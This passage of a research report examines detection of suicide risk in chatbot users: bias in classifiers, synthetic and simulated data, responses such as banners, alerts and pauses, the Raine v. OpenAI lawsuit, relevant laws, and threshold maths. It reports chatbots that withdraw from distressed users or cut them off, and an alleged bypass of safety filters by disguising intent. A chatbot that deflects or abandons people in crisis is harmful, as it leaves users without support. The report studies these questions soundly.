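Small numbers also make it hard to prove that a gap exists. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (2026) reports lower sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients, and in some cases a sensitivity of zero for Black patients. But for one outcome, the test data included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%. The test data for another outcome included twelve such patients. Not every model has a gap. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* (2026), a study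 of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids, found comparable error rates for Black and White patients.

Death records are closer to a chatbot's data because they contain written text. In *Using natural language processing to improve suicide classification requires consideration of race*, Rahman, Mozer and colleagues trained classifiers on 2017 case narratives from 37 American states, using known suicides as positive examples and known homicides as negative ones. They then applied the classifiers to deaths whose intent officials couldn't determine. The classifier trained on all races together labelled fewer than half of those deaths as suicides. Their analysis suggested that official figures undercount suicides among Black people and that race-specific training data might reduce the problem. They also found that the phrases that best predicted suicide differed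 systematically by race.

That last finding matters most for a text detector, because it means a phrase can be strong evidence in one group's records and weak evidence in another's. But other people wrote these narratives after the deaths, so the differences may partly reflect how investigators describe Black and White people. The researchers also couldn't check which classifications were correct, because nobody knows the true cause of an undetermined death.

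### Whether general models still need specialised examples

A large language model might seem to make much of this unnecessary, because its developers train it on text from many countries and communities. It may already have learned the slang, the running drill and the Spanish idiom.

The widest comparison supports part of this argument. In a study summarised by Krishnan and colleagues, Kalinich and colleagues (2026) tested 127 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from three families and had between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They performed three tasks, including detecting suicidal ideation, on synthetic text that psychiatrists had reviewed. Performance depended mainly on how recent and how large a model was, and on whether its developers had trained it to follow instructions in general. Versions fine-tuned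 for mental health, medicine or safety did not reliably outperform the models they were based on.

A company choosing a model should therefore be sceptical of a "mental health" label and would often do better with a newer, larger general model. Fine-tuning on counselling or medical text doesn't necessarily expose a model to the way teenagers talk to each other. Examples from the company's own users can still help. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Chinese group chats they wanted it to classify, it overtook the much more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro. Krishnan and colleagues got a smaller gain without fine-tuning, by adding labelled posts from the same forum to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt. The share of posts it assigned to the correct level rose from 60% to 65%.

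The two sets of findings are compatible if fine-tuning helps because its examples match the target users, not because they are about mental health. This is only an inference, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on the same people.

The texts in Kalinich and colleagues' test also limit what it can show, because people or models wrote them for an evaluation. Krishnan and colleagues describe the task as a yes-or-no question about suicidal ideation. A model could do very well on it and still misunderstand the indirect messages that real users send. All five general models that Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Several of the researchers who compared the 127 models also ran a preregistered study of conversations, *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli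 and colleagues, 2026). They reported that the course of a conversation can make models worse at detection relative to clinicians. Newer, stronger models may have narrowed these gaps.

Prompting greatly reduces the need for labelled training data. A developer can write a definition of passive ideation once and apply it in any language the model can process. But the model's ability to connect a particular expression with that definition still depends on its pretraining, the initial training on huge quantities of text. Private messages between 15-year-olds are harder to collect for this purpose than public web pages. The developer could explain some expressions in the prompt, but would need someone who uses them to supply the list and keep it up to date.

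A company that prompts a model instead of training one still needs just as much labelled test data. It has to collect real messages from teenagers, Spanish speakers and other groups to find out whether its prompt works for them. The moderation API performed worse on a clinician's short sentences than on Reddit posts, which shows that results from one kind of text may not hold for another. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their own results carry over to chatbot conversations.

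### Collecting and labelling the missing examples

The most direct remedy is to collect examples from the people whom the data leaves out. Random sampling is a very slow way to do this. Suppose a company wants 100 genuine cases from a group that makes up 10% of its users, and that OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent applies to them:

100 / (0.10 × 0.0015) ≈ 667,000 users

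Reviewers would have to check a week of conversations from about 667,000 people. If they could sample only from the group in question, that number would fall to about 67,000. Active learning would reduce it further, but it uses the existing classifier to select messages, and that classifier is least reliable for this group.

Conversations are fairly easy to sample by language or declared age but harder to sample by race or sexual orientation, because most products don't know these things and users have good reason not to want a company to infer them from their chats. It is usually better to recruit volunteers who agree to donate conversations, as Qadir and colleagues' participants did, even though volunteers aren't a random sample of their group.

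The same problem limits the race-specific classifiers that Rahman and colleagues suggest. A death record includes the person's race, but a chatbot would have to ask for it or guess before choosing a classifier. Splitting the data also leaves each classifier with fewer examples. One classifier trained on a wider range of people avoids both problems, as long as its developers still measure the results for each group.

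Good examples are of little use if their labels are wrong. An adult may read "I'm dead" in a teenager's chat as distress when a classmate would take it as laughter. Qadir and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insiders' labels tended to outperform those trained on third parties' labels. In their own dataset, the young people marked their conversations as safe or unsafe, but researchers decided whether each segment was a disclosure, a story about someone else or hyperbole. The researchers could read the whole conversation but did not have the writer's explanation of it.

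People from a community know what an expression means there, while clinicians know how to grade the risk once the meaning is clear. A sensible process would have community members explain a message, or correct a misreading of it, before a clinician assigns a risk level. This costs more than using either group alone. It also asks people from communities with high suicide rates to read distressing messages from people like themselves, so the precautions for labellers matter even more. And a handful of advisers can't represent everyone who shares their age, language or background.

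### Writing examples with a language model

Synthetic data is much easier to obtain. A language model can write thousands of examples in an afternoon, and nobody has to give up a private conversation. Lompo (2026) wanted one such dataset for a guardrail that had to work in English and French, and considered the existing public datasets too focused on adults, too clinical or too narrow in the signs they covered. Lompo planned to define those signs before generating any text, and to account for differences in gender, income, mental-health history and culture.

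The suicide-prevention guardrail that Mila (2026) announced in July was also trained on synthetic text. Its developers wrote what ROOST calls "constitutional prompts" to generate it. The term usually refers to instructions built around a written set of rules, which here would distinguish replies that encourage or assist suicide from acceptable ones. They also released the prompts so that others can reproduce or extend the data. ROOST says the method can be adapted to other languages and social contexts. A team that wanted examples in Portuguese could edit the prompts and generate a new set.

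Synthetic training text suits this guardrail better than it would suit a detector of at-risk users. The guardrail checks a chatbot's replies, so language models write both the training examples and the texts it checks. Users' messages come from people, and a model asked to imitate a distressed 15-year-old may write more clearly and more like an adult than a real 15-year-old would.

Even for replies, the test results show the risk of relying on one source of examples. The guardrail's near-perfect score came from synthetic examples made by the same process as its training data, so the test couldn't measure how well it handles cases that process leaves out. Recall was lower on indirect cases written by people. Those cases were meant to be harder, so distribution shift may not explain the whole drop, but they give a more realistic idea of what to expect.

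The clearest comparison for users' messages is still Markov and colleagues' experiment, in which synthetic texts improved the classifier far less than a similar number of labelled texts from real traffic. The gap would probably be smaller now because language models write far better than they did in 2022, but better writing doesn't guarantee that synthetic texts reflect a realistic mixture of people.

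### Simulated patients and real populations

An obvious way to make synthetic data represent different groups is to tell the model whom to imitate. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) tested whether the simulated people resemble the real groups. The audit used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, inexpensive models of the kind a company might choose to generate data in bulk.

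The prompts described people by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, in 120 combinations. Half read like a clinician's notes and half like the person's own description. For each prompt, the models had to answer several questionnaires according to how likely the symptoms were for such a person. Each of the four models answered every prompt 30 times, for a total of 28,800 sets of answers.

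Keough focused on the PHQ-8, which asks about eight symptoms of depression and gives a score from 0 to 24. Keough left out the ninth question in the longer version, about thoughts of death or self-harm, so that the models wouldn't refuse to answer. The real scores came from a large US health survey. Because the survey can't identify transgender people, the comparison below covers only simulated cisgender people.

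| Group | Real average | Simulated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | +3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | +3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | +3.92 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | +2.75 |

The models overstated depression in every group, most of all among low-income people. Part of the low-income excess arose because the prompts also said the person was on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The simulated low-income people scored 4.21 points higher than real low-income adults on Medicaid. Overall, 18.2% of the simulated people reached the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

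The simulation also got the differences between groups wrong. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. In the simulation, they scored 0.13 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Two of the models kept the direction of the real gap and two reversed it. The gap between Hispanic and White adults also disappeared.

Simulated transgender women scored 10.14 on average, compared with 7.41 for simulated cisgender women, and simulated transgender men scored 9.93, compared with 6.57 for simulated cisgender men. The gap ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points depending on the model, and no national survey provides a figure to check it against. A classifier trained on these simulated people could learn to treat being transgender in itself as a sign of risk.

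The most worrying omission for anyone building a detector is severe cases, meaning people who score 20 or more. About one real adult in 170 scores that high, so a population sample of 14,400 would include roughly 85. The simulation produced none among its 14,400 cisgender people. All 16 severe cases in the audit were transgender people.

None of this would be obvious to someone reading the cases one by one, because 97.3% of simulated people above the threshold for moderate depression met a basic diagnostic rule about which symptoms must be present. When a model answered the same prompt twice, its two scores fell in different severity categories about a third of the time.

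Some of the excess may come from the comparison, because the survey used interviewers for most of the years covered and people tend to admit more symptoms in private. Depression has also become more common. The excess over the most recent survey, from 2021 to 2023, was about one point smaller but still present in every group. The design also partly explains the missing severe cases, since repeating one description 30 times can't be expected to produce the full variety of real people.

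Keough concludes that developers shouldn't use such output as synthetic data, because generating more of it repeats the distortion instead of averaging it out. This evidence is indirect for a suicide detector, because the models filled in depression scores, wrote no messages and were not asked about suicide. Developers can also correct the proportions by requesting a fixed number of severe cases for each group. That wouldn't correct the wording, and a model that gets a group's symptoms wrong may also get wrong how people in that group describe them.

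A separate source of test data would expose some of these mistakes. Sword Health trained its MindGuard classifiers on synthetic conversations between two AI agents, but had ten clinical psychologists play patients with different backgrounds and levels of risk for the test set. The company says this captured expressions of risk that synthetic generation alone can't produce. The psychologists still imagined their patients, so their messages can't replace messages from the groups themselves. Testing on users simulated by a model would be worse, because the model could remove a real difference between Black and White users and an auditor would then find none.

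## What a flag sets off

The harm a wrong flag does depends on what the product does next. If a classifier wrongly flags the student's "I just want it all to stop" and the product shows a helpline number, the student can ignore it. A message to the student's parents is harder to undo, and a police visit is harder still. A company that uses these stronger responses therefore needs stronger evidence before it acts, which affects where it sets the threshold.

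### A banner with a helpline

The mildest response displays helpline details without changing the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner on Claude.ai lists services near the user from a directory maintained by the organisation ThroughLine. Users can dismiss the banner, and their account is unaffected whether or not they seek help. The helplines receive nothing from the conversation, so outside Anthropic only the user learns of the flag.

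The banner can also offer a tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a safety plan. A safety plan is a short personal guide to someone's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. It takes about five minutes to write, ideally when the person feels steadier, so the tool could be useful to someone who was only having a bad night.

A false alarm does little harm here, and Anthropic would rather offer support to people who don't need it than miss somebody who does. But a false alarm can keep a needed banner from appearing, because the banner won't show again for about two hours. Suppose it appears at one in the morning because of the message about exams, and the student closes it. If the student writes at half past one that they don't want to wake up, no second banner will appear until about three, and Claude's own reply will have to offer the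 support. A shorter interval would reduce this problem but would more often interrupt a novelist writing about suicide.

### Whether people use the number

People may not contact a helpline when a chatbot recommends one. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental-health crisis. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, though most respondents had used ChatGPT. None of the respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," and eventually went to sleep.

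Many did do something constructive. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. A third had chosen a chatbot because they feared that other people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. These reasons help explain why helplines did so badly, since calling one means talking to another person.

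This is weak evidence about people at risk of suicide, because only four of the 53 respondents described active suicidal ideation. Even if none of four people calls a helpline, the true rate of calling could be as high as about 53%, at the 95% confidence level. The respondents were also unusually positive, with 79% satisfied with the conversation they described. People whose crises ended worst are the least likely to fill in a survey.

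Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental-health advocates, who suggested that a chatbot take smaller steps before a referral, such as asking whom the person might go to tomorrow or helping them practise what to say. In medicine, a "warm handoff" goes further, because one provider puts the patient directly in touch with the next. A banner is much closer to an electronic referral, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

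### Changing the conversation

A flag can also change how the chatbot answers. The mental-health app Ash checks its chatbot's replies more closely for a few turns after a flag. In September 2025, OpenAI was beginning to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

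With either method, nobody outside the company learns of the flag, and the user may not notice it. The benefit is a safer reply when a bad one would do the most damage. After a false alarm, the student might wait longer for an answer or get a question about their mood when they wanted help with chemistry.

A model that takes over halfway through also has to continue from what the previous one wrote. Anthropic tested how well models recover in this situation, using real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental-health struggles that users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly, and newer models had to continue them as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, but the older Opus 4.1 only 36%. Routing is therefore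 most useful when the second model can change course.

Some products stop the conversation. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) states that the company's chatbot, Pi, will interrupt conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm. Besides directing the user to crisis services, Pi may temporarily pause the chat so that the user takes a break.

A pause can interrupt a harmful exchange, but it also leaves the user without whatever support the chatbot was providing. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself harm them. A mistaken flag ends the student's revision session, while a correct one may leave them alone at one in the morning with a phone number they don't want to call.

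### A chatbot that stops inviting people to talk

A chatbot can become less open to conversation even when no rule ends the chat. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found this tendency in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They recruited 40 mental-health professionals and three trainees to play fictional clients. Each conversation had seven messages, each introducing one new risk factor, such as hopelessness, an earlier suicide attempt or non-suicidal self-injury. The participants put the messages into their own words and judged the model's 829 replies.

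Only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem. An invitation was about a sixth as likely in the seventh reply as in the first. When the client disclosed past self-injury, for example, the estimated probability fell from about 5% to 0.8%.

Nearly all of the model's replies expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, and they named the risk more often as the disclosures accumulated. But only 41% gave a specific resource such as a helpline. Judd and colleagues worry that people who chose a chatbot to avoid stigma could feel rejected when it sends them elsewhere for help. They also cite clinical research finding that asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, so there is little reason for a chatbot to avoid the subject.

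The experiment doesn't show that risk caused the withdrawal. Every message added a risk factor, so risk rose with the length of the conversation. OLMo-2 might also offer fewer invitations as a long chat about gardening goes on. Testing it on harmless conversations would separate the effect of length from the effect of risk. The researchers tested one model from early 2025, so the percentages can't be applied to current chatbots. They also didn't measure how people in distress reacted to the model's replies.

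There is some evidence that commercial models have improved. Anthropic used longer conversations to test whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

### A person who checks the flag

Some services have a person check each flag before anything else happens. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) describes how this works at Supportiv, an American service where people with similar problems talk in small online groups. All the authors work or have worked for Supportiv, which offers its service through employers and health plans and has a commercial interest in a good result.

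Every group has a trained human moderator, and a small classifier scans the messages for signs of suicide risk. When it flags one, the moderator reads it in context. If the concern seems real, the moderator asks, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" People who say no can stay in the chat. If someone says yes or can't commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours, the moderator moves them out of the group to a page of crisis lines and emergency numbers.

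In data from 2024, moderators began this assessment an average of 71 seconds after the classifier's flag in cases of active suicidal ideation. The standard deviation was 89 seconds, so some people probably waited several minutes. The referral to crisis resources appeared an average of 245 seconds after the moderator's last question, which brings the typical total to more than five minutes. The researchers explain that moderators and other members often kept talking to the person during this time.

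| | Moderator judged there was a suicide risk | Moderator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged it | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Classifier did not flag it | 1,799 | 140,666 |

Moderators judged more than half of the flags to be false alarms, for a precision of 46%. The false alarms had very little effect on users, because a moderator who was already following the chat decided not to start the assessment. Supportiv could therefore use a sensitive classifier.

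The moderators also found 1,799 cases that the classifier had missed, or one in eight of those they identified. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can't find such cases. The true number of missed cases is probably higher, because the classifier was scored against the moderators' judgment, and anyone both overlooked appears in the table as correctly left unflagged.

The study can't show how much the referrals helped. The researchers measured changes in mood during the chats but left out the 5,472 cases of active ideation, because the referral interrupted those conversations. A referral also separates someone from the group they were talking to, so a mistaken referral does more harm than a mistaken flag.

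### Telling a friend or a parent

A general chatbot has no moderator in the room, but it can alert somebody who knows the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that began in May. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, the alert goes through three steps:

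1. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
2. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
3. If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message with advice on how to check in.

The message gives the general reason for concern but no details or transcript. Still, the user may have wanted to keep even the mention of self-harm private. After a false alarm, the student would have to explain to a worried friend that what they had written was about exams, and might be more guarded with the chatbot next time. Human review should make false alarms rarer, but it also lets strangers at OpenAI learn what happened.

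Unlike a banner, a friend can visit, listen or help find a doctor. But the feature only works for people who set it up before a crisis, and those who turn to a chatbot because they fear judgment or don't want to be a burden seem especially unlikely to nominate anyone. An hour is a long time in an emergency, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how often reviewers meet that target.

If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the system can alert the parent when it detects acute distress. The teenager doesn't choose who receives the alert. A correct alert may do more good than any other response, because a parent can stay with a child in danger and arrange care, but a parent may also be the cause of the distress.

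In Ajmani and colleagues' survey of adults, about 40% had turned to AI after a painful event in a relationship. One person's only source of support was the boyfriend they were having problems with, and another hadn't told family or friends that they were LGBTQ+. An alert could lead a hostile parent to search for the reason, and monitoring software in schools has already outed students. Even a correct flag carries this risk, because a suicidal teenager can also be unsafe at home.

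### Calling emergency services

Calling emergency services may save the life of someone in immediate danger who is unable or unwilling to ask for help, but it also brings the most serious harms. People who had experienced suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that such "active rescue" can go badly, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. If chatbots could call the police, some users would presumably stop telling them about suicidal thoughts too.

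As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases to law enforcement. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report imminent threats to other people but was not reporting self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

A banner can still lead to emergency services indirectly. According to Anthropic's help page, helplines generally keep conversations confidential but may make an exception for an immediate, serious risk. In that case, the decision comes from a trained person who has been able to ask the caller questions.

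### What each company has published

OpenAI uses the widest range of responses among the large companies. The table combines information from the companies' own pages and Saltz and Leibowicz's review, and several products may have changed since the dates shown.

| Company and product | Published response | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Helplines, routing to other models, alerts to parents, and alerts to a chosen contact after human review | September 2025 to May 2026 |
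| Anthropic, Claude.ai | Banner with local helplines and a safety-planning tool | Undated help page |
| Google, Gemini | Crisis resources, without continuing the conversation | February 2026 |
| xAI, Grok | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | February 2026 |
| Meta, Llama | Blocking, banners and other measures that developers can choose to enable | February 2026 |
| Inflection AI, Pi | Crisis resources, with possible interruptions and pauses | December 2025 |
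| DeepSeek | No public policy on suicide or self-harm | February 2026 |

### Raine v. OpenAI

Detecting risk is of little use if the response doesn't change anything. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI, alleging that detecting the risk in his conversations had changed nothing.

Tech Policy Press reported the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline "but never stopped" it. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported a further allegation that OpenAI was able to identify and stop dangerous conversations and direct users to safety resources.

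The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation API gave a final image from Adam a self-harm score of 0%, according to Courthouse News. If both claims are correct, the system missed the risk in the image and also failed to act strongly enough on the 377 flags. A better classifier might have corrected the first failure but not the second. Even with a threshold of 90%, the system would have had 23 opportunities to respond.

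In October, Adam's family added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened its rules in the months before his death and that the earlier rules would have kept ChatGPT from discussing self-harm with him (Ostrovsky, 2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that a full reading of the chats supports this and that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also argued that he broke the terms of use and deliberately bypassed the safety filters by disguising his intentions. The family dispute OpenAI's account and blame the company for releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety.

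Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times while a separate system flagged 377 messages. If so, the product repeated its mildest response as the evidence accumulated. A system that counted flags for each account could have moved to a stronger response, such as human review. To judge how well that would work, a court or researcher would need to know how many other users had similar counts and what their conversations were about, since a novelist's account might also have hundreds of flags.

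The family want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents more control and automatically end conversations about suicide or self-harm methods. Ending these conversations would stop the chatbot from giving dangerous information, but it could also cut off someone in crisis, the harm that Saltz and Leibowicz warn about. A chatbot that refused to discuss methods but kept talking about the person's distress would avoid much of this conflict.

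The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered it coordinated with other suits, 13 in total (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These steps are procedural and don't establish what caused Adam Raine's death or whether OpenAI is liable.

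Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, though their accusations cover a wider range of conduct (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### What the law requires

California's SB 243 requires crisis referrals from companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The referrals are part of a protocol that operators must have to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Operators must also publish the protocol's details on their websites.

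From July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous year and describe the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the law doesn't specify which methods qualify.

New York's law on AI companions took effect earlier, in November 2025. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and must refer users to crisis services. The law doesn't require an annual report, and the state's attorney general enforces it, whereas in California people injured by a violation can sue. Neither law requires a company to have a person review flags or to alert anyone other than the user.

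The published protocols show how much freedom this leaves. Inflection AI cites the California law and promises an immediate acknowledgement of the user's distress, a referral through ThroughLine and regular safety tests. Anthropic's protocol has similar provisions but doesn't cite a law. It adds a procedure for assessing how specific and imminent the risk is when users or outsiders report a concern. Both companies say they use evidence-based methods, but neither protocol names a clinical scale such as the C-SSRS or gives a threshold, a sensitivity or a false positive rate, so readers can't tell how often a flag is right.

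California's annual reports won't necessarily fill that gap, because they count referrals rather than people at risk. A company could double its total by lowering the threshold for a referral. If Anthropic counted every banner, its figure would include banners shown to novelists, and one person who kept writing about suicide for six hours could account for three banners. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If each of those had been a crisis notice under the California law, the company's total would have risen by more than 100, with no sign that they all went to the same teenager.

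## Where to set the threshold when real risk is rare

A detector can be right about 99% of harmless messages and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Genuine cases are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless messages produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

### Precision at a low base rate

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Genuine cases make up a share p of all messages, and the detector flags a share s of them, which gives sp. The other messages make up 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − c of those. Precision is the genuine flags divided by all the flags:

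precision = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent, or 500 in every million. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 475 of those 500 and miss 25. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,500 messages, producing 9,995 false alarms.

precision = 475 / (475 + 9,995) ≈ 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 flags are wrong. The same detector would have 99.4% precision on a test set where 65% of posts were high-risk, as in the Reddit corpus that Krishnan and colleagues collected. They warn readers not to use their corpus to predict precision in a real product.

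OpenAI accepts that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With the sensitivity and specificity used above, fewer than one in a hundred positive results for that disease would be correct.

The positive likelihood ratio, s / (1 − c), is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a genuine case than a harmless message. Here it is 95. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculated that a tool needs a ratio of 99 to reach 50% precision at a 1% base rate, and doubted that suicide prediction could achieve ratios that high. At a base rate of 0.05%, the same precision requires a ratio of 1,999, so a detector with 95% sensitivity could wrongly flag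 only about one harmless message in 2,100. That is a very demanding target, even though recognising what somebody has written is easier than predicting a death.

False alarms also add up over a user's messages. If someone sends 200 harmless messages in a week and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster among certain users, such as novelists, so fewer users would get them but some would get many. A company that measures false alarms only per message could easily overlook how many a single user gets.

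### Adding a second stage

A slower second classifier can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity and checks only the 10,470 messages that the first stage flagged. It would still flag 451 of the 475 genuine cases, along with 200 of the 9,995 false alarms.

| | Genuine cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 95% |
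| Both stages, independent errors | 451 | 200 | 69% | 90% |
| Both stages, second wrongly confirms 14% | 451 | 1,399 | 24% | 90% |

The middle row assumes that the two stages make independent errors, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to flag a harmless message the first stage wrongly flagged than any other harmless message. This is unlikely, because the first stage's false alarms are the messages that most resemble a crisis, such as exaggeration, fiction and worries about a friend.

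The last row shows what could happen if the second stage also performs poorly on them. The 14% is roughly the false positive rate of Verily's crisis filter on messages written by people. Precision drops from 69% to 24% with the same second classifier.

Shared errors have the opposite effect on recall. If both stages miss the same indirect messages, the second stage loses fewer of the cases that the first one caught, and overall recall stays closer to 95%. Developers can measure the overlap by testing the second stage on messages that the first stage flagged. A random sample of traffic would contain too few difficult messages.

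### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

Precision alone can't determine whether a threshold is right, because 21 unnecessary banners may be acceptable when 21 unnecessary police visits are not. Let q be the probability that a particular message is genuine, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

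q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The harm from missing a case is the harm the response would have prevented, not the full harm of a death. If a banner changes the outcome for one at-risk person in a thousand, failing to show it to an at-risk person does, on average, about a thousandth of the harm it was meant to prevent. People who argue that no number of false alarms can outweigh a death leave out the probability that the response would have prevented that death.

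The costs below are invented to show how the rule works. One unit is the harm done by one unnecessary banner.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Respond if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Human review | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Alert to a friend or parent | 500 | 4,500 | 10% |
| Police visit | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80% |

Given these trade-offs, a 3% chance that the student's "I just want it all to stop" is genuine would justify a banner and a human review but not a message to the student's parents. No single threshold would work for all four responses. A threshold of 0.1% would send the police to large numbers of people in no danger, and one of 80% would withhold the banner from most of the people it could help.

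Whether a second stage is worthwhile also depends on how much harm is assigned to each kind of error. In the million-message example, waiting for the second stage would avoid 9,795 unnecessary banners but miss 24 genuine cases. With the values used here, missing those cases would do more than twice as much harm as showing the unnecessary banners, so the product should show the banner after the first flag. Alerts are different because, if every first-stage flag sent one, the false alarms would do about 5 million units of harm and the correct alerts only about 2.1 million units of good, which is worse than sending no alerts. If the two stages make independent errors, sending alerts only after both would reduce the harm from false alarms to about 100,000 units.

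A police visit fails the test even at 69% precision. The probability that police are needed would be lower than 69%, because "genuine" in the example includes passive thoughts of death, and police are needed only if someone is in immediate danger. A company considering police visits needs a separate estimate of the probability of immediate danger.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a company's threshold how much worse it considers a missed case than a false alarm. A company that alerts parents at a 10% probability treats a missed case as nine times as bad. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it might "raise an alarm when there isn't real danger", but that it considered this better than staying silent. This shows that OpenAI considers a missed case worse, but outsiders can't calculate how much worse without the threshold.

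### Why the score must be a real probability

The cost rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of messages scored 0.10 show real risk, as do about 80% of those scored 0.80. Many classifiers produce numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated.

Artificially balanced training data is a common cause of overestimated risk. Developers often repeat rare examples or discard common ones until the categories are the same size, as the team behind the German helpline classifier did. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested this practice with logistic regression. Balancing did not improve the models' AUC, but it made them strongly overestimate the probability of the rare category, especially for rarer events.

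Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of genuine and harmless messages and gives a new message a score of 0.9. In the training data, that meant odds of 9 to 1 that the message was genuine. If the messages are otherwise similar, the odds in real traffic are much lower:

9 × (0.0005 / 0.9995) ≈ 0.0045

The real probability is about 0.45%. Under the illustrative costs, the correct response is to show a banner, but a product that treated the score as a probability would call the police.

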